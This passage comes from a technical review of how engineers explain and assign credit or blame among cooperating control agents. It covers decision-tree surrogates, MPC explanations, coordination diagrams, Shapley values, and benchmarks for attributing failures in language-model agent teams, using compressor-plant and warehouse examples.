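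Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and ran them ten times. The coordinator, using GPT-4.1, chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of them when its instructions included a few worked examples, and for 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 88.7% with the examples and 85.0% without them. In a separate test with ten requests for new controllers, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error.

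These figures measure whether the system picked the right tool and wrote working code, not whether its explanations were true or useful. The team judged the explanations on a few examples, without involving operators or comparing them to another system's answers. One example does show what the approach can do. When a target changed, the level in one lower tank first moved the wrong way, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. The simulation showed that this would have helped that tank but worsened the same problem in the other lower tank and made control worse overall.

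A simulation of two agents needs both policies. Suppose an engineer replays the compressor surplus with A doing nothing and B's actions copied from the log. The log includes a cut of 3 units that B made a minute later, when the air from both compressors had pushed the pressure too high. In the replay, supply would match demand at 10 units until B's copied cut reduced it to 7. The replay would show a shortage, but B's policy would not have made that cut at normal pressure.

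### Policies written as rules

Engineers can get a readable policy by training a set of rules or a decision tree directly, or by fitting one as a surrogate that imitates a neural policy. In his survey, Saulières counts 54 works that train readable policies directly and 34 that fit surrogates, half of them decision trees. To fit a tree, software runs the neural policy, records what it does in many situations, and searches for a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to the same actions. An operator might then read, "If pressure is below 7.8 bar and the demand forecast is rising, start the second compressor."

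A surrogate learns most from the situations that appear most often in the records. Bezold and colleagues warn that surrogate trees and rule tables may be less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data. In a plant, these are often the conditions that people need explained.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, published in July 2026, reports how much of an agent's behaviour such rules can miss. The researchers trained two robots to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse with 32 shelves on an 11 × 10 grid. They chose a small vocabulary to describe what a robot observes within three squares, such as what it is carrying and where the nearest requested shelf is. They then recorded the robots' observations and actions and used a program to search for the shortest set of rules that would produce the same actions.

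In words, one rule is that the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. Another is that it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east. Both make sense, but the rules gave the robot's actual action in only about 8% of cases early in training and almost 30% at the end. The match was best for loading and unloading shelves and poorer for movement, where several routes may be equally good. It was generally worse when the researchers applied the same rules to larger warehouses.

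This measure doesn't count cases where a rule suggests an action that the robot doesn't take, so the rules may be even less accurate. They describe sensible behavior for a warehouse robot, but leave about 70% of the real robot's actions unexplained.

The rules can mention the other robot's position, but scrambling that information affected the match less than scrambling any other term. The robots may mostly ignore each other, or the rules may miss the moments when they react to each other. The two robots' rules also became more alike during training, but similar rules don't prove that the robots coordinate, which is one reason other researchers summarise joint behaviour directly.

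### An open model that operators still switch off

Model predictive control (MPC) is an established method for processes with many interacting variables. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the process over a fixed period and finds the sequence of moves that best meets its objective within the limits. It carries out the first move, then repeats the calculation. Engineers can inspect the model, objective and limits, so MPC should be easier to explain than a neural network.

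Operators still struggle with model predictive control (MPC). *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Ranjan and Kaisare) cites earlier work in which operators switched MPC off because its moves differed from their own or because they didn't understand them. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) notes that operators may mistake correct behaviour for a malfunction. For example, an operator running the upstream part of a process may not know that the controller is responding to a downstream variable.

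In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found that tables of numbers spread over several screens did not help operators monitor and diagnose MPC effectively. In *Explainable LP-MPC*, Siang and O'Connor (2025) report that plant staff still often search large tables to find out why a controller is cutting the feed rate.

Siang and O'Connor use shadow prices, which give the change in cost if a limit were relaxed by one unit. Their method splits each shadow price into contributions from the variables that the controller can still adjust. In their small example, a shadow price of −56.22 consists of −81.37 from one variable and +25.14 from another, apart from rounding. The first variable holds the process at that limit, so the method pairs that variable with the limit. An operator can then read a short list of pairs instead of the tables.

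MPC also acts on problems it predicts. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with a limit of 25 °C, where the controller starts cooling because it predicts 28 °C three steps later. A method that scores only the current readings will miss this reason. The paper's system looks for the limit that forced the action and solves the control problem again to check whether the limit would be broken without it. It also uses a map of physical relationships and patterns in past data, and a language model writes the final text.

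In the greenhouse, the system scored 0.478 for agreement with reasons that people had identified, compared with 0.311 for LIME, an attribution method similar in purpose to SHAP. Two to three days of adjustment for each application raised the score to about 0.88. Before adjustment, the system scored 0.394 for a building and 0.406 for a chemical process. Removing the patterns in past data raised the chemical process score slightly, to 0.415, although Naagarajan and colleagues describe every source of evidence as essential. Experts rated the explanations 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust.

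The method needs access to the controller's optimization problem, so it does not yet work for learned controllers that have no explicit model. If a learned agent elsewhere in the plant changes the load, the MPC model treats the change as an outside disturbance, so the explanation would include the disturbance but not which agent caused it or why.

### Should the controller itself be readable?

A readable policy avoids any mismatch between explanation and model. It also lets engineers check the rules before the controller starts, which is harder with a neural network and a separate explanation. The low match in the warehouse study is a reason not to rely on surrogates, but it is not an argument against controllers built from rules in the first place.

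The usual objection is that a short list of rules may control the process less well. Post-hoc explanation avoids this loss because, as Garg and Srinivasan note, it doesn't affect the model's performance. None of the studies above trained both a neural policy and a readable one for the same plant and compared their costs, so we can't tell from them how large the loss would be. It probably varies a great deal. The compressed-air agent depended mostly on pressure and the demand forecast, so a small tree might come close to its 4% saving. A controller with hundreds of interacting variables would probably need a much longer list of rules.

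Operators switch off MPC controllers even though every equation in them can be inspected, which also weakens the case for readable policies. Readable rules would mainly help engineers who have time to study them, and operators would still need a short explanation of the current situation. For a controller with few inputs, it makes sense to train a readable policy first, compare its performance with a neural network's in a simulator, and use the network only if the difference is too large.

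Two readable policies can still interact to produce a surplus if neither refers to the other compressor. But an engineer who has both policies and a model of the tank can predict the surplus with simple arithmetic, which is much harder with two neural networks.

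## Explaining how agents coordinate

Even if the agents' policies are neural networks that nobody can interpret, engineers can run the agents many times and describe what they do together. A policy summary describes this behavior compactly by showing which agents usually complete which tasks, in what order and with whom.

Performance figures can't replace such a summary, because teams with similar results may coordinate in substantially different ways, as *Coordination Matters* (2026) points out. For example, two warehouse teams might deliver the same number of items an hour, even if the robots in one share the work evenly and a single robot does most of it in the other. A supervisor who wants to take a robot out of service needs to know how its team divides the work.

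Kayla Boggess and Lu Feng at the University of Virginia and Sarit Kraus at Bar-Ilan University did much of the work on these summaries. They began with centrally controlled teams and later moved to agents that act separately.

### Summaries for a central controller

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) assumed one joint policy that receives every agent's state and chooses every agent's action. In their main example, a drone and two ground vehicles carry out a simulated rescue mission. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and a ground vehicle, removing an obstacle requires both ground vehicles, and any of the three can fight the fire.

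Users first choose yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. Software then runs the trained policy, groups situations with the same feature values into one abstract state, and counts how often each joint action leads from one abstract state to another. For the rescue mission, this produced 63 abstract states and 577 transitions, which is still too many to read.

The software therefore looks for the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the software gives each transition with probability p a length of −log p, which turns the product into a sum. The most probable path is then the shortest one, which a standard route-finding algorithm can find. The result is a chart with one row per robot and one column per step. Here, the drone and one ground vehicle rescue the victim, then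 the two ground vehicles remove the obstacle, and finally the drone fights the fire.

The most probable path can still be unlikely. If each of a path's 20 transitions has a probability of 0.9, the whole path has a probability of about 12%.

### Why the agents don't follow a requested plan

Users may also have a different plan in mind, and want to know why the agents don't follow it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users specify which robots should do which tasks in what order. For two tasks, the software translates the request into this formula:

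P>0 [ ◇( τ₁ ∧ ◇ τ₂ ) ]

Here τ₁ is the first requested task, done by the requested robots, and τ₂ is the second. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means the probability is above zero. A program called a model checker searches the abstract states for a path that satisfies the formula.

Abstract states cover only behaviour the software has sampled, so if the model checker finds no path, the software runs the policy again from the situations that came closest to the request. If there is still no path, it identifies the first task that fails, explains the failure, changes the request as little as possible to fix it, and checks again.

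In one example, the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, robot I to rescue the victim alone, and the robots to fight the fire last. The software first explains that the robots have to fight the fire before they remove the obstacle. It then corrects the order and finds a second failure, because robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

Explaining an infeasible request took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes. The slowest case, with nine agents and three failures, would miss the 45-second deadline in the sample requirement for the compressor plant.

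The explanations use the word "cannot" when the robots don't complete a plan, but the software checks only what the trained policy does. The robots might be able to complete the plan under another policy, so an operator who takes "cannot" literally might give up on a change that engineers could achieve by retraining.

### Merging separate records into one diagram

With decentralized execution, each agent has its own record, and the records may not share a clock. Boggess and colleagues developed a method for this case in November 2025. The software uses rewards and changes of state to infer when an agent completed a task, which turns each record into an ordered list of tasks. It then merges the lists:

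1. Create a starting point.
2. Go through one agent's list. If a task is new, create a node for it. If it already has a node, add the agent's name to that node.
3. Draw an arrow to each task from the agent's previous task, or from the starting point if it is the agent's first.
4. Repeat this for every agent, then delete each arrow that a longer route makes redundant.

The method assumes that agents that share a task complete it at the same moment, so shared tasks connect the lists. The result is a Hasse diagram, the usual way to draw an ordering in which some pairs of items have no fixed order.

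Suppose agent 1 does A and then C, agent 2 does B and then C, and agent 3 does D. Agent 1's list creates A and C, with an arrow between them. Agent 2's list creates B, adds agent 2's name to the existing C, and draws an arrow from B to C. Agent 3's list adds D. The finished diagram has three branches, two of which meet at C:

- start → A (agent 1) → C (agents 1 and 2)
- start → B (agent 2) → C (agents 1 and 2)
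- start → D (agent 3)

No arrow is redundant here. But if agent 2 had also helped with A before doing B, there would be a route from A through B to C, so the software would delete the direct arrow from A to C.

Four tasks can happen in 24 orders, and this diagram allows 8 of them, because A and B can swap places and D can come at any point. A timeline that listed the tasks as D, A, B, C would be a guess at one of those 8 orders.

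Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never contradicts an agent's list and that every agent's complete list appears in it. The proof doesn't show that the lists are correct, so if the software wrongly infers that an agent completed a task, the diagram will contain the same error.

### "When", "why not" and "what"

Users can ask three types of question, which Boggess and colleagues introduced in 2022 and adapted for separate agents in 2025. The table shows the answers for the example above.

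| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do agents 1 and 2 do C? | A and B must be complete. D may need to be complete |
| Why don't they do C when only A is complete? | B is not complete. D may also need to be |
| What do the agents do after A? | C. They may also do B and D |

To answer the "when" question, the software writes a row of ones and zeros for each node, with a 1 for every task completed by that point. Nothing shows whether D came before or after C, so the software marks D as uncertain and enters a 1. The row for C is therefore A = 1, B = 1, D = 1.

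The software then applies the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which finds a minimal logical formula that is true for the rows where the agents did C and false for the other rows. With a single run, the formula is simply A ∧ B ∧ D. Suppose agent 3 breaks down in a second run and never does D, but the others still complete C. This adds the row A = 1, B = 1, D = 0, and the two rows combine:

(A ∧ B ∧ D) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬D) = A ∧ B

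Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The answer does not include D, because the second run showed that the agents can do C without it.

For a "why not" question, the software compares the situation the user asks about with the situations in which the agents did complete the task. For a "what" question about task A, it lists the tasks directly after A as certain and the tasks with no known order relative to A as possible, which requires no minimization.

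The minimization can be very slow. In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to 3ⁿ / ln n, where n is the number of conditions, so going from 10 conditions to 20 multiplies the work by about 45,000. Engineers therefore tell the software in advance which agents and features are relevant to each task. In the 2022 experiments, this filtering reduced the time for a "when" question about four rescue robots from more than an hour to 31 milliseconds. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered method took about 4 seconds.

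The filter also removes coincidences. When Boggess and colleagues left it out, their method answered that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground vehicle does not detect the fire. But the filter can also remove a real dependency that nobody expected. If engineers think two units in a plant don't affect each other, the explanations will never show that they do.

The word "must" can also mislead, because it means only that a task came first whenever the agents succeeded in the recorded runs. If agent 1 always fetches a tool before helping with C but never uses it, the software will still report that agent 1 must fetch the tool. Operators who mistook an important sensor for a cause will probably also assume that C requires the tool. Engineers could test this in a simulator by preventing agent 1 from fetching the tool and seeing whether the agents still complete C.

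### How large the explanations get

The table shows the largest setting in each of the four simulations Boggess and colleagues used in 2025. The comparison methods draw a separate graph for each agent and merge single-agent explanations.

| Simulation | Nodes in joint diagram | Nodes in separate graphs | "When" conditions, new method | "When" conditions, merged explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
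| Search and rescue (9 agents, 7 tasks) | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 possible | 54, all shown as certain |
| Foraging (9 agents, 9 tasks) | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 possible | 104, all shown as certain |
| Warehouse (4 agents, 19 tasks) | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 possible | 267, all shown as certain |
| Pressure plates (7 agents, 6 tasks) | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 possible | 20, all shown as certain |

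The joint diagrams stay small because they have one node per task plus the starting point, however many agents there are.

Each diagram covers only one run, so Boggess and colleagues suggest predicting future behaviour by simulating many runs and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent. This doesn't work for the nine rescue robots, because no diagram occurred twice. The researchers note that the number of arrows in these diagrams took only six values. However, two diagrams with the same number of arrows can show completely different orders.

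In the warehouse, all 153 conditions came out as uncertain, which Boggess and colleagues attribute to the robots' highly asynchronous execution. The diagrams had 19 arrows for 19 tasks, so each task had only one direct predecessor, and no two robots' lists shared a task. The records therefore contained almost no information about the order of different robots' tasks. An answer with 153 "may" conditions is more accurate than one that wrongly presents 267 conditions as certain, but neither would help an operator much.

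Many plants could avoid this problem because their data historians timestamp readings. If two clocks agree to within a second and the tasks are a minute apart, engineers know which task came first. They would need to write "may" only when events are closer together than the clock error or when the records have gaps.

### What the user studies measured

| Year | Participants | Comparison | Average correct answers |
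|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | Summary chart against an animation | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 |
| 2022 | The same 116 | Filtered against unfiltered answers | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 |
| 2023 | 88 | All failures in a plan explained against only the first | 3.1 against 0.6 of 4 |
| 2025 | 20 | Joint summary against separate graphs | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 |
| 2025 | 21 | Answers with "may" against merged single-agent answers | Significantly more on "when", "why not" and "what" |

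The new method did better in every comparison, but some of the questions made this likely. For one question in the 2025 study of explanations, participants had to select every task that could happen next. The merged explanation listed only tasks that were certain to happen, so even someone who read it perfectly would miss those that were possible but not certain.

Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that, in an example from the 2023 study, participants could not answer correctly without the second explanation, which the comparison method left out. The comparison group scored 0.6 out of 4, lower than the average of 2 expected from guessing yes or no. Either the comparison explanations misled people or many participants chose "not sure".

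The studies therefore show that the new explanations contain information that the others lack and that people can use. They don't show that a Hasse diagram is the best way to present it. In the 2025 study of summaries, participants saw a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order, instead of the diagram. Boggess and colleagues adapted single-agent methods for the comparison because they knew of no existing method for decentralized teams. A harder test would be to compare the new explanations with a single timeline of all the agents' tasks, which engineers could make from ordinary logs.

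In the 2025 study of summaries, participants rated the joint version slightly higher, and only for completeness. Participants in the study of explanations rated the new version higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, and didn't take longer to answer.

All the participants came from university mailing lists, and in 2025 they were in their early to mid-twenties on average. They answered survey questions about robots that move between squares in grid worlds, and had no alarms to handle or process to keep running. Understanding a team better may also not help people work with it better. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that status explanations from an agent teammate did not improve immediate performance in a study of 38 people, mostly young and used to gaming. The sample was too small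 to detect medium-sized effects.

### Finding tasks in a continuous process

In a grid world, the designers define the tasks, and a reward marks the completion of each one. Work in some industrial systems also divides naturally into units. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), a simulation study of train rescheduling, uses separate learned policies for dispatching and routing, so each departure is a distinct decision that could become a node in a diagram. The compressors have no such tasks because they adjust their output continuously.

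An engineer could define "A raises its output by at least 2 units" and the same for B as individual tasks, and "the pressure returns to normal" as a shared one. When both agents respond to the shortage, the diagram would have arrows from both increases to the return to normal, which looks like successful teamwork. If the agents do this in every run, the answer to "When does the pressure return to normal?" would be that A and B must both raise their output, although one increase would have been enough.

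Adding "the pressure exceeds its upper limit" as another event would reveal the problem, but somebody has to think of it first. The diagram also wouldn't show an agent raising its output by 1.9 units, because that change is below the threshold.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) also divides continuous behaviour into named pieces, such as slowing down or changing lanes. Each piece has conditions for when it can start and when it ends, and software matches recorded driving to these pieces. A language model then explains the behaviour by running experiments in a simulator. It can change what one vehicle does, remove a vehicle or add one, and the other vehicles respond according to their own policies.

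In the compressor plant, removing B would show that A can restore the balance alone, which the diagram can't reveal.

The system, called AXIS, explained ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. With each of five language models, it raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% over the comparison method. But the evaluator was another language model, so the figure doesn't show whether people would find the explanations correct or useful.

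Another approach needs no named tasks. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) explains simulated swarms by adding a virtual agent that the real agents can't detect. Software places the virtual agent at many positions, gives the policy the observation that agent would have at each one, and maps how sharply it would turn. The map shows how individual responses could produce a pattern across the group. Because the real agents don't react to the virtual agent, the map can't show how they would respond to a real one.

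### A numerical warning of poor coordination

Engineers may also want to know where coordination is likely to fail before they try to explain it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare how much reward the agents expect. If all the agents share the same reward, their estimates should be roughly equal. For two agents, the difference is

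gap = | max Q₁(o₁, a₁) − max Q₂(o₂, a₂) |

where Q₁(o₁, a₁) is agent 1's Q-value for action a₁ after observation o₁, and "max" selects its best action. If one agent expects 100 and the other 20, at least one of them is wrong about what will happen next, though they may simply have observed different things.

Gross and colleagues used large gaps to choose starting situations for tests. This found more failures than random testing or a genetic search in most configurations of four benchmark simulations. They counted a run as a failure if its total reward was too low, so the results don't show whether the agents coordinated badly or one of them acted badly alone. The method also misses problems that develop later in a run. It works only for agents that choose actions by Q-values, and testers need access to those values. The agents can share one network or have one each.

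The gap can be small even when the agents coordinate poorly. If the two compressor agents use identical networks and receive the same pressure reading, their expectations are identical and the gap is zero, yet both respond and cause the surplus.

### Coordination written as code

Engineers could also use policies that are readable from the start. Saulières describes MAVIPER, which trains decision trees for several agents and produced better and more robust policies than its baselines. More recent projects use language models to write the policies as programs. Lin and colleagues did this for small games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the approach to agents that respond to each other's strategies and reports performance competitive with its baselines.

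*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) is closer to industrial use. The researchers, some of whom work at the warehouse automation company KNAPP, tested their method in detailed simulations of six KNAPP warehouses. A coding agent repeatedly changed a program that coordinates the robots, tested it and looked for bottlenecks. In the largest warehouse, with 65 robots, the final program completed 775 orders an hour, 58.9% more than KNAPP's own method. Its advantage was even larger in four of the other five warehouses, but KNAPP had not tuned its method for those, so the comparison in the largest warehouse is the fairest.

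Part of the program makes decisions that are easy to explain. It lets a robot move only if its path can't collide with a stationary robot or another robot's current path, and if all the robots could still return to a network of safe positions afterwards. If the program logged which condition failed, a supervisor could find out exactly why a robot was waiting.

The rest of the program is harder to follow. Eder and colleagues describe policies of this kind as fully transparent, but concede that the code accumulates closely connected rules of thumb and is hard for developers to audit or modify. They measured the program's throughput but did not test whether warehouse staff could understand its decisions.

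Individual changes to such a program can be easier to explain. *Late Autumn* (2026) describes coding agents that adapted a general robot planner to one warehouse, where about two thirds of the free floor was corridors one robot wide. The researchers read all 102 changes that had improved the best score. Three separate searches had found the same two rules, which a supervisor could understand without reading any code. Robots leaving a corridor get priority over robots entering it, and the planner avoids assigning jobs that lie behind an occupied part of a corridor. These rules accounted for 28% to 67% of the improvement in those searches.

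Readable code can still be misleading. *RELIC* (2026), which generates a separate program for each role in a team, warns that these programs can contain redundant branches and that an expression's plausible appearance is not evidence that it is useful. To find out whether a rule matters, engineers need to remove it and run the simulation again.

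## Dividing responsibility for an outcome among agents

Engineers can also rerun a simulation without one agent to see what that agent contributed. In the compressor plant, removing either agent makes the surplus disappear, so each appears to have contributed all of it. To divide an outcome among several agents, engineers have to look at what each combination of agents achieves.

### Shapley values for agents

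Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for players who share a payoff. SHAP uses his formula to score a controller's readings. For agents, the share of agent *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, S is a group without agent *i*, and v(S) is the outcome when only the agents in S are working. As in SHAP, the result is an average over every order in which the agents could join.

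In an invented heating plant, agents A and B each run a heat unit and agent C runs a storage tank. Their savings in euros an hour are v(A) = v(B) = 2, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 4, v(AC) = v(BC) = 5 and v(ABC) = 12. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 7 | 0 |
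| C, B, A | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 |

C saves nothing alone, since a tank is useless without heat to store, but it still gets 3.67 of the 12 euros because the other two save much more with it.

Removing one agent at a time gives a different ranking. Removing only C reduces the saving by 8 euros, and removing only A or only B reduces it by 7, so C now ranks first. These three reductions add up to 22 euros, although the plant saves only 12. They are still the right figures for a manager who wants to know what switching off C would cost, while Shapley values are suited to dividing the credit.

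### What replaces an absent agent

Calculating v(AB) requires deciding what happens to the storage tank while C is "absent". *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared three substitutes for an absent agent's actions in simulated games: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen agent still in the team. In an apple-harvesting game, the scores for doing nothing and for copying another agent differed by 73.1 reward units on average. The whole team earned about 450, or roughly 90 for each of the five productive agents, so the choice of substitute changed the scores by most of an agent's share.

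Heuillet and colleagues preferred to replace an excluded agent with one that does nothing, because an agent that moves at random can do damage, such as stripping apple trees so that they stop producing. In a plant, doing nothing can also cause damage. Leaving a valve in place while the pressure rises may cause a shutdown, and nobody would let an agent move valves at random on real equipment. Engineers can therefore try these substitutes only in a simulator. They could often use the old controller as the substitute in the real plant, as the Darmstadt network does whenever its storage temperature leaves the permitted range. The score then measures the learned agent's contribution relative to the old controller's.

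The choice of how to treat an absent agent can decide who gets the blame. Suppose v is the surplus in the compressor plant, which is 3 units when both agents respond. If an absent agent does nothing, there is a surplus only when both are present, and each agent scores 1.5. Now suppose the old controllers replace absent agents, with compressor A's covering ordinary shortages and compressor B's staying in reserve. The surplus then appears whenever the learned agent B is present, whichever controller runs A, so B scores 3 and A scores 0.

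The measure of the outcome matters too. An engineer might instead count how much the agents reduce the gap between supply and demand, whether that gap is a shortage or a surplus. With idle substitutes, either agent alone closes the gap of 3 units. The two together turn a shortage of 3 into a surplus of 3, so the gap is just as large and v(AB) is zero. Both Shapley values are also zero, even though each agent would have solved the problem alone.

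### Cheaper estimates

N agents can form 2ᴺ groups, counting the empty one. That is 8 groups for 3 agents, 1,024 for 10 and 1,048,576 for 20. If the results vary by chance, engineers have to simulate each group many times.

Heuillet and colleagues therefore used sampling. For each agent, their program repeatedly picks a random group, runs one episode with the agent and one without it, and averages the differences. With 1,000 repetitions per agent, this took about ten hours for five agents on a six-core desktop processor. Sampling saves little with three agents, but with 20 it would need 40,000 episodes, compared with more than a billion if every group were run 1,000 times.

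In a game where three equally fast predators chase one prey, the sampled values differed from the full calculation by 5% on average. They also ranked the predators in the same order as their number of catches, but this is a weak check because a predator can contribute by driving the prey towards another without catching it. The harvest game provided a better check. The sixth agent's score was close to zero, and the team's reward stayed at about 450 when the researchers removed that agent.

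These scores are averages over many episodes, and Heuillet and colleagues stress that the scores can't explain a single episode or action. They could help operators decide whether a plant needs a sixth agent, but they can't show why the plant shut down on a particular day. To find that out, an investigator would have to recreate that day's state and disturbances in a simulator and compare the groups of agents from that starting point.

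Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a measure whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents:

importance of agent *i* = average over all steps of (r − r₋ᵢ)

The measure compares r, the team's reward at one step, with r₋ᵢ, the reward at the same step if agent *i* does nothing. To do this, the program copies the simulator once for each agent. With 20 agents, the full Shapley calculation took about two hours for one step. The faster measure correlated strongly with Shapley values in a foraging game and a simulated warehouse. It also correctly ranked three foraging agents that the researchers had given different abilities.

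The formula has two weaknesses for industrial use. It removes one agent at a time, so in the heating example it would rank C first. It also counts only the reward in the same step. A warehouse robot that clears the way for another robot's delivery a minute later gets no credit. The formula would also miss the effect of an extra 3 units of air, which take minutes to push the tank pressure to its alarm limit. The copies are also a practical problem, because a detailed plant simulator may be too large to run many times at once.

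Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, trained a second set of agents to identify which original agents matter at each moment. Each "masking agent" can replace one original agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. They therefore learn not to replace an agent's action when a random one would substantially lower the team's reward, and the method counts that agent as important at that moment.

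The researchers tested this on seven tasks from combat, football and navigation simulations. At each step they randomised the action of the agent that a method ranked highest, and compared the change in reward with the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. The new method scored 11% to 118% higher than three alternatives. In the largest task, with 27 agents, the alternatives did about as well as picking an agent at random, or worse.

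This test favours the method because both use random actions. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the top-ranked agent's actions with actions from successful earlier games instead of random ones. The reward in a football task rose by 1.44 with the new method's ranking, and changed by between −0.63 and +0.07 with the other methods' rankings. In a survey of 36 people, 75% thought the new method's choices fitted their intuition better, but this doesn't show that the choices were correct.

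Importance in this sense also differs from causation. An agent that correctly keeps a relief valve shut would rank as very important, because opening the valve at random would be costly, but the agent may have had nothing to do with the event under investigation.

### Finding the faulty step in language-model teams

Teams of language-model agents leave readable logs, though these are imperfect evidence. Researchers have tried giving the log of a failed run to another language model, called a judge, and asking it which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

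Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a dataset for it called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and treat the earliest decisive mistake as the cause. Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 systems that answer questions by searching the web and reading files. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

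The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at identifying the right step, with 14.2% accuracy compared with about 12% for guessing. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. Totals over many failures were more reliable. In the one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive mistakes, so they might help a team decide which agent to improve even if they can't reliably assign responsibility for an individual failure.

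Newer tests show moderate progress. *DeFA* (2026) used three language models to rerun the approach of reading a log one step at a time. The models identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 22% to 27%. In about 60% of the failures, they came within three steps of the right one.

Two papers from October 2026 question what such scores mean. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared attribution methods with rules that always name the same position in the log. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for other shortcuts in three newer datasets, Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run. AFTraj mixes inserted errors with natural ones,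 and the task in Aegis is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation.

| Test | Attribution method | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system: step | 8.8% at best in 2025, 28% for the best method since | 12%, always the last step |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams: step | 25.5% at best in 2025, 52% for the best method since | 16%, always the first step |
| Retail customer service: step | 12%, from the agent's internal activations | 96%, always the last step |
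| Who&When Pro, agent in a text game: step | 58.8%, GPT-4.1 | 99.7%, the last step that contains any reasoning |
| AFTraj, natural failures: step | 54.5%, GPT-4.1 | 20.0%, a word-based classifier that reads one step at a time |
| Aegis: exact set of faulty agents | 20.7%, GPT-4.1 | 1.5%, all agents |

In the text game, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so the stopping point revealed where the error was. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. On Aegis, under a more lenient score that gives credit for partly correct sets, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, barely more than the 49.2% earned by blaming every agent. Plant operators who want to buy such a tool should therefore ask how well it performs on natural failures and how much it improves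 on the best simple rule. None of these tests involved industrial equipment.

The customer-service result has another cause. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained a step after which success was impossible. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the label marks the point where it stopped. These tests used single agents, but a plant has the same problem when neither compressor responds to a shortage. The pressure falls even though no agent took a wrong action, so an investigator who must name one step has to choose it by convention.

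Other researchers test a diagnosis by experiment. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for a diagnosis if the proposed correction works on replay, but notes that the corrected step need not be the earliest cause, since a later step might just have been a good opportunity to rescue the task. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step under the same policy to see how the likely outcomes shift, and uses Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes. Software tasks are simple to replay, but a plant can't take back air that is already in the tank, so replay there would again need a simulator.

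### Contribution, fault and liability

Sometimes any one of several corrections would have been enough to prevent a failure. In such cases, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies preset principles to separate the step that introduced an error from steps that only carried it out or passed it on. These principles go beyond cause and effect because they include a judgment about which agent should have acted differently.

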